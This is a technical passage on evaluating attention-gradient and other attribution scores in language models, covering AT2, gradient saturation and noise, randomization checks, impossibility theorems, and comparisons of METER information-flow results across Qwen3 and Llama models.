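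AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, summarizing news and answering questions, and on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. It predicted the effects of deleting text better than average attention or the size of the input gradients did, and about as well as ContextCite-style scoring that used many deletions per prompt. On Phi-3.5-mini, it worked well even though average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

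So in these models the attention weights do contain the information needed to predict deletion effects, but a plain average discards much of it. This is the best recent reply to the 2019 objections, though it doesn't show that any single head's weights explain an answer.

The attention-gradient score also gives every head a coefficient:

$$\sum_h A_h(i,j)\,g_h(i,j)$$

Here the coefficient $g_h(i,j)$ is the gradient, which needs no training and varies with the prompt and the pair of tokens. AT2's coefficients stay the same for every prompt, but they are learned from real deletions and so don't shrink when the model is confident. We can't tell from the experiments which works better, because the gradient baseline used input gradients rather than gradients with respect to attention.

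Training AT2 took about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of a single run. Making 32 deletions in each of METER's 500 annotated passages would take 16,000 short runs. An analyst could then compare AT2 with the published flows on passages left out of training.

### Saturated and noisy gradients

The most familiar weakness of gradients is saturation, which makes influence look small when the model is confident. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?* proposes adding second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes and can be large where the gradient is close to zero.

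The earlier example of a confident answer shows how far this can help. The evidence contributed 4 points to a logit difference of 4.6, and removing it raised the loss by 0.43. With $p=0.99$, the first two terms of the Taylor expansion give

$$\underbrace{(1-p)\times4}_{0.04}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\times4^2}_{0.08}=0.12$$

Adding the second term triples the estimate, but it is still far below 0.43. Differentiating the logit difference is simpler and avoids this source of saturation. The paper's alignment scores exceed the maximum possible under its own definition, so we can't tell from its results how well the method works.

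Noise is a separate problem, because a gradient can change sharply between two almost identical inputs, giving a token with no real effect a small random product. Suppose this noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 and is independent across the 3,906 pairs between non-evidence and option. The signed products would average to within about 0.0002 of zero, but their absolute values would average 0.008, however many pairs were added.

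Segment flows therefore have a noise floor. Part of METER's steady flow from the non-evidence could be this noise, but we can't tell how much from the published values. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with small random changes. For the attention-gradient score, an analyst would have to average the signed products over the copies before taking absolute values, or the noise would stay in the result.

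### Randomization tests

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. Plain gradient maps changed, but some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map for a trained network and a partly randomized one, because the maps mostly traced edges in the picture.

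Attention-gradient flows need the same test because some of their patterns, such as the zeros under the causal mask and part of the decline towards the last layer, come from the architecture. The test is easy to run:

1. Load the model's architecture with random weights.
2. Run the same prompts and compute the same segment flows.
3. Randomize only the top few layers of the trained model and repeat.
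4. Compare all three sets of flows, layer by layer.

When Qwen3-4B answered METER's discovery questions correctly, evidence tokens scored, on average, 1.79 times as high as non-evidence tokens. If a model with random weights gave a ratio near 1, the trained weights would have to account for the difference. If it gave a ratio of 1.6, position or length would explain most of the difference.

Training a language model on random labels takes too much compute, but the analyst can instead recompute the flows with the loss for another answer option. The flows for B should differ from the flows for A. This check fails when two letters have nearly all the probability, because the gradients of their losses then point in almost exactly opposite directions. Taking the absolute value makes their flow shares almost the same, a problem the analyst can avoid by using signed products.

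### What the impossibility theorems prove

People sometimes cite Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, as proof that saliency can't work. Their main theorem is narrower. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores of all features add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black image.
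- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose an analyst uses such a score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves near the actual input $x$, for instance that it rises with feature $j$ or that it falls. Let Spec be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the analyst correctly keeps it. Let Sens be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the analyst correctly switches to it. The theorem states that

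$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}$$

for every rule that uses only the attribution. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no rule beats guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the range under study. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions with either behaviour near $x$ and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

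An example with one feature, whose actual value is 1 and baseline is 0, shows why the theorem holds. One model is $f(x)=x$. The other rises to 1.5 at $x=0.75$, then falls with a slope of −2. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

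The result extends beyond rare worst cases. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25 and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but tested no language models. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

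The theorem doesn't cover the attention-gradient score, because the score's products don't add up to the change in output from a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But that guarantee doesn't extend to predicting the effect of deleting a sentence, which is a large change.

The theorem comes closer to covering Hao and colleagues' integrated attention scores, which add up to the difference between the output with and without a layer's attention. Applying it to these scores would require treating attention weights as the features and showing that the layers above are rich enough, which the paper doesn't do.

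*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally good model on the second. A faithful ranking then has to differ between the two models, so it can't be stable. This matters to someone who wants one ranking to hold for every retrained version of a model, but it doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model.

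Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. In one of their examples, this takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features. Testing the effect of removing whole sentences from a four-sentence passage takes only 16.

### Tests in which the source is known

Deletion tests measure influence without establishing where an answer came from. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built prompts in which the answer reveals its source. They first asked a model a question without a passage, for example where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answered "Newport", they added a passage placing the headquarters in Ankara. They could then attribute an answer of "Ankara" to the passage and an answer of "Newport" to the model's memory.

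They used four kinds of context:

| Context | Example |
|---|---|
| One conflicting passage | Newport County is based in Ankara |
| One irrelevant passage | A wrestling company is based in Santiago |
| Two conflicting passages | Newport County is based in Ankara; Newport County is based in Calgary |
| One irrelevant and one conflicting passage | The wrestling company in Santiago; Newport County in Ankara |

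The tests covered four datasets. Passages averaged about 40 tokens in two of them and 450 to 700 in the other two. The five models were GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues compared four methods. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with padding and measures the drop in the answer's logit. Integrated gradients averages input gradients along a path from an all-padding prompt to the actual prompt. The attention method uses the weights of the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer. Their own method, MechLight, picks one head from any layer by comparing how much each head favours the passage's answer over the remembered one.

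For each method, they measured how much the five highest scores reduced the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. They also checked how high the method ranked the answer word in the passage, using the mean reciprocal rank. With one conflicting passage, the typical results were:

| Method | Uncertainty removed | Rank score of the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
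| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | 0.147 |

Attention and integrated gradients barely showed which source the model had used, though integrated gradients was good at finding the answer word when the model did use the passage. A heat map can therefore highlight the right word and still be useless for telling whether the passage affected the answer.

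With two passages, attention and integrated gradients usually failed to show which one the answer came from. In long prompts, attention and MechLight favoured the earlier passage, while feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, nearer the question. These position biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages. Accuracy generally fell with length, and in ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with long passages, all four methods had trouble ranking the answer word among the top ten.

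The comparison favors MechLight because its rule for choosing a head depends on whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, which is what the scores are supposed to reveal. In METER, an analyst doesn't have that information. The result for attention is also narrower than its name suggests, because heads in other layers may contain information that the last layer lacks. That would fit both AT2 and the audio-visual model whose late attention carried no information to the answer.

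A method could do well on a deletion test and still be poor at identifying the source. In Qwen2.5-7B with one conflicting passage, masking the tokens that attention ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than masking any other method's top tokens, on both datasets for which the paper gives figures. Yet attention was one of the two worst methods for identifying the source.

Sun and colleagues didn't test attention multiplied by its gradient, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. There is still reason to expect trouble, because taking the absolute value gives a passage a high score whether it supports the model's answer or works against it. The passage about Ankara scores high when the model answers "Ankara", but also when it answers "Newport" from memory. An analyst can test this with a few hundred conflicting passages by checking whether the flow out of the passage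 can be used to tell answers based on the passage from answers based on memory, once with absolute values and once with signed products.

### Comparing methods at equal strength

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) try to improve the deletion tests. They start from two existing measures that treat each word's score as a probability. Comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability, which should change the output a lot. Sufficiency keeps each word with that probability, which should change the output only a little.

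Methods that generally assign words higher scores keep or remove more of them, which can distort the comparison. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores reached a sufficiency of 0.132 and no established method in the comparison exceeded 0.089, so taken literally, the results would mean that random scores explained the model better than any of them.

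Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that all methods keep the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, two words with scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha=0.5$ the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, but the words' ranking doesn't change. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

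They also introduce Grad-ELLM, a close relative of the attention-gradient score:

$$H_i=\max\!\Big(0,\;\lambda_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial o_t}\cdot v_i\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the logit of the next token, $o_t$ is the attention output at the position that writes it, and $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is a rescaled similarity between query and key, which is less concentrated on a few tokens than the attention weight. Grad-ELLM discards negative contributions instead of taking their absolute value, and it uses only the row of the writing position. The averages over five datasets, with higher values better, were:

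| Method | Llama: comprehensiveness | Llama: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness of the nine methods in both models, but not the best sufficiency. Its large lead in Llama comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398 and attention scored 1.574. On the other four datasets, it averaged 0.550 and attention averaged 0.567. Huang and Chan also chose the best-performing number of layers separately for each dataset and model.

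These results give little reason to think that a gradient reliably improves on attention. They don't rule out a difference either, since all the methods did better than random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the words. The test isn't very informative for prompts like METER's, where one sentence may decide the answer, because it can't distinguish the methods when only a small fraction of the words is kept or removed.

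### Long prompts

Zhang and colleagues' hidden-password test extends to 10,000 tokens. Their results for Mistral-7B give the share of the total score that went to the instruction, the password sentence and the question:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Multiple of equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1 → 1 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.4 → 1.6 |
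| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 1.9 → 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 2.8 → 7.8 |
| Attention bias optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% | 6.3 → 21 |

All the shares fall, but the multiples in the last column rise. Much of the fall comes from dilution by irrelevant tokens. The gradient methods have a different problem. Even at 1,000 tokens, they are less than twice as good as giving every token an equal score.

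Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimization, adds a number to each prompt token's attention scores and tunes these numbers to make the answer more likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. The penalty favours concentrated scores, which accounts for part of the method's lead.

Gradients did better in a second experiment. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the tokens from long prompts and asked Qwen3-14B the questions again. It answered 79.6% correctly when the tokens were scored by gradient norm and 81.2% when they were scored by AT2, against 45.5% for the equal-score baseline. With 90% of the tokens deleted, the figures were 41.0%, 56.0% and 3.6%. A method can therefore rank tokens usefully even when its scores are poor estimates of how much each part of the prompt contributed. Neither experiment included attention multiplied by its gradient.

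### Objections and checks

| Objection | What it shows | Which score it affects | Which check answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different attention can give the same output | Several tokens may carry the same content | Attention weights; the attention-gradient score too | Pre-softmax gradient, or masking the token |
| Models can learn to hide attention | Low attention doesn't prove that a word went unused | Attention weights; the attention-gradient score if content moves through other tokens | Delete the words from the prompt |
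| Sinks absorb attention | Totals depend on where the sink is and how strong it is | Attention totals; the attention-gradient score less | Recompute without sink tokens and report the sink's weight |
| Heads differ in usefulness | A plain average can hide the information | Average attention | Learn head coefficients from deletions |
| Gradients saturate | A small score can hide a large influence | All scores based on a single gradient | Logit difference, integrated gradients or deletion |
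| Gradients are noisy | Irrelevant tokens get positive scores | Scores with absolute values | Average signed products over slightly altered inputs |
| Some saliency maps survive randomization | A pattern may come from the architecture | Some image methods; the attention-gradient score needs testing | Compute the flows with random weights |
| Impossibility theorem | Some scores can't reveal local behaviour in the worst case | Complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients | Ask a precise question and query the model directly |
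| Known-source tests | Highlighting the right word doesn't reveal the source | Last-layer attention and integrated gradients; the attention-gradient score needs testing | Passages that contradict the model's memory |
| Unequal deletion tests | A method can win by keeping or removing more words | Comparisons between methods | Fix the expected fraction of words |
| Long prompts | Irrelevant tokens take up most of the total | Scores expressed as shares | Compare with equal scores, and delete low-scoring tokens |

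## Comparing scores across models

Li and colleagues traced information flow in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. For correct answers to discovery questions, the flow shares were:

| Flow | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence → option | 0.1690 | 0.1682 | 0.1086 |
| Non-evidence → option | 0.0945 | 0.0856 | 0.0592 |
| Question → option | 0.2508 | 0.2048 | 0.1471 |
| Option → answer position | 0.4685 | 0.5243 | 0.6614 |
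| Remaining pairs | 0.0173 | 0.0171 | 0.0238 |

Llama's evidence share is about a third lower than the Qwen models', and its shares for the question and the non-evidence are also low. These values are shares of a total, so Llama's large flow from option to answer position lowers its other shares. The lower evidence share therefore does not by itself show that Llama uses the evidence less.

### Ratios instead of shares

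Dividing the evidence flow by the non-evidence flow cancels out the total flow. The resulting ratio is 1.79 for Qwen3-4B, 1.96 for Qwen3-8B and 1.83 for Llama, so Llama falls between the two Qwen models.

We can also ask what Llama's evidence share would be if its flow from option to answer position had the same share as in Qwen3-4B. Scaling up the other four flows in proportion gives

$$0.1086\times\frac{1-0.4685}{1-0.6614}=0.170$$

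Qwen3-4B has 0.169. The larger flow out of the option therefore accounts for the whole gap.

The same division for all the published columns gives:

| Evidence ÷ non-evidence | Qwen3-4B: right | Qwen3-4B: wrong | Qwen3-8B: right | Qwen3-8B: wrong | Llama: right | Llama: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1.79 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.05 | 1.83 | 0.98 |
| Intervention | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
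| Counterfactual | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The most consistent result in METER's flow data is on discovery questions, where the ratio is 45 to 47% lower for wrong answers than for correct ones in all three models. When the models are wrong, a typical evidence token has about the same score as any other token in the passage.

On the harder questions, however, the ratio is about 20% lower for wrong answers in the Qwen models but only 1% lower in Llama. Llama's published evidence shares fall for wrong answers (from 0.0595 to 0.0493 on intervention questions), but its non-evidence shares fall almost as much. Li and colleagues describe the patterns in all three models as highly consistent. The evidence share does move in the same direction in all three, but its change relative to the rest of the passage differs between models.

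The ratio can't show how much the option drew on the passage as a whole, because it would stay at 1.83 if both flows were ten times weaker. It also leaves out the flow from the question, which falls too when Qwen3-4B answers counterfactual questions wrongly. Like the flows themselves, the ratio doesn't capture indirect routes or signs, and noise moves it towards 1.

So Llama's options may still draw less on the whole prompt. Li and colleagues blocked attention only in Qwen3-4B, so they did not test how much the other two models depended on the flow from evidence to option.

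### Differences in design

Two models that use the evidence in the same way can still get different scores because they differ in several other features, such as depth. The two Qwen models each have 36 layers and Llama-3.2-3B has 28, so layer 24 is 67% of the way up in Qwen but 86% in Llama. Researchers usually correct for this by plotting flows against relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers) and averaging within equal bands of relative depth.

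Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, aligned 20 models from six families in this way. They had each model reproduce memorized training text while they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer. They averaged the resulting importance scores over the heads of each layer and normalized for the number of layers. The profiles were similar within a family (close to 0.9 on average among the Pythia models) but less so between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed most from the rest.

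Matching layers by relative depth therefore doesn't guarantee that they perform the same function. A step that one family completes at 40% of its depth may come at 60% in another. The study concerns memorized text, not reading, but it is a reason to test at least two models per family. METER has only one Llama model, so we can't tell whether that model's large flow out of the option is typical of Llama models, typical of small models or specific to this one.

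Raw scores depend on the number of heads. The two Qwen models have 32 heads per layer and Llama-3.2-3B has 24, so a sum over heads would be a third higher in Qwen if the heads contributed equally. Averaging over heads removes this difference, and so does taking the ratio between flows in the same model.

Differences between tokenizers are harder to correct for. Suppose an option token receives a total score of 0.6 from the evidence in two models, but one tokenizer splits the evidence into 12 tokens and the other into 15. The mean scores are then 0.05 and 0.04. If the second tokenizer splits the whole passage equally more finely, the ratio of the mean evidence score to the mean non-evidence score doesn't change. But tokenizers tend to split names and rare words most, so if the evidence contains more of them than the rest of the passage, the ratio falls too. Adding up the scores within each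 word and then averaging over words corrects for this.

It also helps to mark the evidence by character position and let each tokenizer map those positions to its own tokens. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, did this for the supporting facts in a reading test, and 86 of 100 examples passed their checks for a unique match. In another part of the study, they note, the choice of text windows depended on the tokenizer and the model's name, so different models may have read different passages. Any comparison of evidence use should give every model the same items.

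Attention sinks differ between families too. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that Llama models begin every prompt with a special beginning-of-sequence token and Qwen models don't. The sink in a Qwen model may therefore be an ordinary word. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) measured sink strength on sequences that repeat one word, except for a single different word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first token scored 0.69 to 0.80 in Llama-3.2-3B, the model in METER, and 0.42 to 0.55 in the older Qwen2-7B.

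A stronger sink could explain Llama's column. Suppose the option tokens in Qwen3-4B gave so much more attention to a sink that all three flows into the option were halved. Dividing by the new total gives the following shares:

| Flow | Qwen3-4B with the three flows halved | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence → option | 0.114 | 0.109 |
| Non-evidence → option | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Question → option | 0.169 | 0.147 |
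| Option → answer position | 0.631 | 0.661 |
| Remaining pairs | 0.023 | 0.024 |

The match is close, but it doesn't prove that a sink is the cause. Anything that roughly halved the flows into the option would have the same effect, including the model actually relying less on the prompt at that point. Reporting how much the option tokens attend to the first token would help distinguish between these explanations.

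It is better to give each model its usual first token and leave that token out when computing the flows than to make the prompts identical by removing the beginning-of-sequence token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that when a model had always seen this token first in training, removing it eliminated the attention sink and greatly reduced performance.

### Differences in answers and prompts

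Uncertain answers can dominate an average of raw scores, and this seems to have happened to different degrees in METER's three models. On intervention questions, the evidence share for all answers together matches a weighted average of the shares for right and wrong answers, with these weights:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all answers | 47% | 36% | 43% |
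| Weight of wrong answers in the average | 85% | 76% | 58% |
| Implied raw scores, wrong ÷ right | 6.3 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that the researchers averaged the raw scores before dividing and that both tables use the same prompts. If so, raw scores were far higher for wrong answers than for right ones in the Qwen models, but less than twice as high in Llama. Llama may have been about as unsure of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

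Besides dividing within each prompt before averaging, an analyst can match for confidence, for example by comparing only prompts on which both models gave their chosen option a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Matching also helps if a model actually works differently when it is unsure, because rescaling can't remove that difference.

Accuracy determines which examples end up in each group. On the 500 annotated discovery questions, the models made these mistakes:

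| Wrong option chosen | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Unfounded claim | 26 | 24 | 34 |
| Contradiction | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Reversed cause and effect | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Total | 87 | 73 | 137 |

Reversals make up 27% of Llama's mistakes and none of Qwen3-8B's. A reversed option repeats the words of the evidence, which should raise the evidence flow. Comparing all wrong answers would therefore mix this effect with the difference between the models. The groups of right answers also differ, because a more accurate model's group includes harder questions.

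The solution is to compare models on questions they answered the same way. Llama answered 363 of the discovery questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 427, so both were right on at least 290. All three models were right on at least 203. For mistakes, the fairest comparison uses questions where the models chose the same wrong option, though there may be few of these.

The prompt template can change the answer position. In a chat template, this position is usually a marker that opens the model's turn instead of METER's final colon, and the flows into it may differ. Mudarisov and colleagues ended their prompts with a colon and no space, so they scored each candidate answer by the first token of a space followed by the word. If an analyst differentiates the loss for "B" when the model would write " B", the analysis concerns a token the model was unlikely to produce. Analysts can check for this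 by testing whether the probabilities of the answer tokens sum to nearly one in every model. Repeating the analysis with a second template is also useful, since a difference between models that depends on the template supports few conclusions about evidence.

Numerical precision can also affect comparisons between models. Mudarisov and colleagues ran their largest model, which has 24 billion parameters, with 8-bit weights, and they warn that its results therefore reflect both the model and the precision.

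### Comparing changes within each model

Most of these problems shrink if the analyst first computes a contrast within each model and then checks whether it recurs across models. Both sides of each contrast then have the same number of heads, tokenizer and usual sink strength. Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong reasoning this way in GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B, looking for the same two patterns in each model instead of comparing scores between models.

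A pattern that repeats across models is stronger evidence when the models are independent. R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B both come from Qwen2.5-32B, so Xu and colleagues' three models represent only two families. Even if a difference were equally likely to go either way in each model, it would go the same way in three independent models a quarter of the time. Luo and colleagues' blocking test is stronger on this point because it used 12 models, though models from the same family shouldn't count as separate confirmations there either.

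The same contrast in information flow can appear in several models without its size being comparable between them. A larger change in flow in one model than in another does not show that the first model gained more from the evidence. When Li and colleagues repeated the evidence in the prompts for discovery questions, the ratio of evidence to non-evidence flow fell by 4% in Qwen3-4B but rose by 12% in Qwen3-8B and 23% in Llama, while accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three (2.1, 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively). On intervention questions, Llama's ratio rose by 22%, but its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, or about two answers out of 500.

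### Comparing interventions

Interventions need the same care, as the study by Mudarisov and colleagues shows. For every token in every head, they kept only the $N$ largest attention weights and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the loss on ordinary web text within 5% of its normal value. In a second version, they rescaled the remaining weights so that they summed to one again. The texts were 1,024 tokens long:

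| Model | Weights needed without rescaling | Weights needed with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

Gemma seems to need 16 times as many tokens as Mistral without rescaling, but one fewer with it. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from how the models react to a lower total of attention, not from how many tokens contain useful information. The same could happen in a comparison of attention blocking if a lab zeroed the weights in one model and masked the scores in another, or if one model tolerated zeroing better.

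When the study's researchers restricted one layer at a time, they kept 128 weights in Gemma, 16 in Qwen and 8 in Mistral. The largest increases in loss were 70.9% in Gemma, 1.86% in Qwen and 0.33% in Mistral. The researchers caution that comparisons between the models depend on these different limits. Gemma had the mildest restriction and the largest effect, so equal limits would probably have widened the gap, but the increases still can't be used as a common scale of sensitivity.

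An analyst can make evidence-blocking tests more comparable by using the same spans, the same band of relative depth and the same blocking method in every model. Each model also needs its own control with random spans, because a block that removes 30% of the attention in one model may remove 10% in another.

Random spans as long as the evidence are also a useful benchmark for comparing flows between models. For each prompt, the analyst records the percentage of these spans that have a lower flow into the option than the evidence does. A result of 90% means the same in a model with 24 heads as in one with 32. The measure stops being informative when the evidence has a higher flow than nearly every span in both models, so the analyst should report it alongside the ratio.

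### How large a difference is real?

Without error bars for METER's flows, we can't tell whether a ratio of 1.96 differs reliably from one of 1.79. The best way to find out is to resample passages with replacement, using the same draw for both models each time, and recompute

$$D=\log\frac{S_A(E\to O)}{S_A(N\to O)}-\log\frac{S_B(E\to O)}{S_B(N\to O)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the models, $E$ is the evidence, $N$ the non-evidence and $O$ the selected option. The logarithm makes a doubling and a halving equally large. Using the same passages for both models removes the variation that comes from some passages being easier to search than others.

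If $D$ varied between passages with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the models shared 300 questions, the standard error would be $0.5/\sqrt{300}\approx0.029$. The difference between Llama and Qwen3-4B, 0.025, would be less than one standard error, and the difference between the two Qwen models, 0.094, would be more than three. Checking whether 0.5 is realistic requires the data for individual prompts.

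Mudarisov and colleagues resampled their documents to estimate 95% intervals. With 2,048 tokens of web text and no rescaling, Qwen-2.5-7B needed 78 weights (95% interval 72 to 102) and Llama-3-8B needed 57 (54 to 96). The intervals overlap over most of their length, so the difference between the models is not clear.

### Models that nobody can score, or only in part

METER could not trace closed models without access to their internals, so its flows come only from models that are much worse at the task than Gemini 3 Pro. This limits what the flows can explain. Gemini 3 Pro answered 73.1% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the traced models.

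Even when a model's weights are open, some of its layers may have no attention weights from which to compute flow. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not flow for Qwen3-Next-80B. Qwen's model card lists 48 layers in 12 groups, each with three layers of Gated DeltaNet followed by one of ordinary attention with an added gate. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which replaces the table of attention weights with a fixed-size memory, so only 12 of the 48 layers have attention weights to multiply by a gradient.

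| Model | Layers with attention weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Not accessible |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B | All |
| OLMo 3 | All, but three in four reach back only 4,096 tokens |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 12 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | One in four, and only for selected blocks of text |

The entry for OLMo 3 follows *ArchSpace* (2026), and the entry for Qwen3.5-2B combines the layer pattern from *ArchSpace* with the layer count from *TokenGate* (2026). A METER prompt fits easily into OLMo 3's window of 4,096 tokens, so the score would cover the whole prompt. In a longer prompt, three quarters of the layers could not attend to evidence outside the window, so the flow from that evidence would be zero in those layers.

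Designs with few attention layers are likely to remain common because they need less computation on long texts and can perform better. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares two 25-billion-parameter models, one with attention in every layer and one with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. The mixed model did better on eight of nine benchmarks.

The same report gives the equations for Gated DeltaNet. Each head keeps a matrix $S$, which it updates at every token $t$ and then reads with the query:

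$$S_t=\alpha_t\left(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\right)S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains, $\beta_t$ how strongly the token writes to memory, and all keys have length 1. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.9 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, a new token with the same key as "permit" leaves 45% of what "permit" wrote, and one with a perpendicular key leaves 90%.

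No attention weight from "permit" to a later token appears in these equations, but we can derive a substitute by writing out the recurrence:

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t}w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\beta_i\,k_i^{\top}M_{i+1}\cdots M_t\,q_t,\qquad M_s=\alpha_s\left(I-\beta_s k_sk_s^{\top}\right)$$

$w_{t,i}$ acts as an attention weight, though it can be negative and the weights don't sum to one. Multiplying $w_{t,i}\,v_i$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$ gives a counterpart to the saliency score. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this kind of rewriting for Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extended it to more designs and included the surrounding gates, convolutions and normalization.

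Those surrounding parts affect segment scores. Gated DeltaNet mixes neighbouring tokens with a short convolution before it computes its keys and values. In Qwen3.5 the convolution spans four tokens, so the value vector at the first word after the evidence also contains some of the evidence. No published study seems to have tested such scores on evidence and answer options, so an analyst should first compare them with the effect of deleting each segment.

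In a model that mixes linear and ordinary attention, scoring only the ordinary attention layers gives a biased picture, because the two kinds of layer seem to do different work. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that linear attention helps build the query and ordinary attention then retrieves the answer. In the Godflesh prompt, the ordinary attention layers might retrieve "permit issues" after the linear layers had identified the missed concert as the subject of the question. The scores would then include the flow from the evidence but omit much of the flow from the question.

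Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adds another difficulty because its attention layers rank blocks of tokens and attend only to the highest-ranking ones. A sentence in an unselected block gets a score of exactly zero, and the gradient doesn't show what would have happened if the model had selected that block. This problem doesn't arise when the prompt is short enough for the model to select every block.

Deleting or replacing the evidence works for every model on the list, as long as a closed model's interface reports the probabilities of the answer letters or the analyst samples enough answers to estimate them. A comparison that includes closed or mixed models should therefore mainly use deletion or replacement, and add flow scores as extra detail for the models that allow them.

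### Reporting checklist

1. Name the exact model version, its numerical precision and the full prompt template, including the first token and the answer position.
2. Give the number of layers and heads, and how many layers the scores cover.
3. Print the formula, with the loss, the label, the place of the absolute value, and the order of averaging and dividing.
4. Mark the segments by character position, and report their average length in tokens for each tokenizer.
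5. Report raw flows as well as shares, and ratios between flows into the same segment.
6. Plot the flows against relative depth before averaging over layers.
7. Give each model's accuracy, its average confidence and its mistakes by type.
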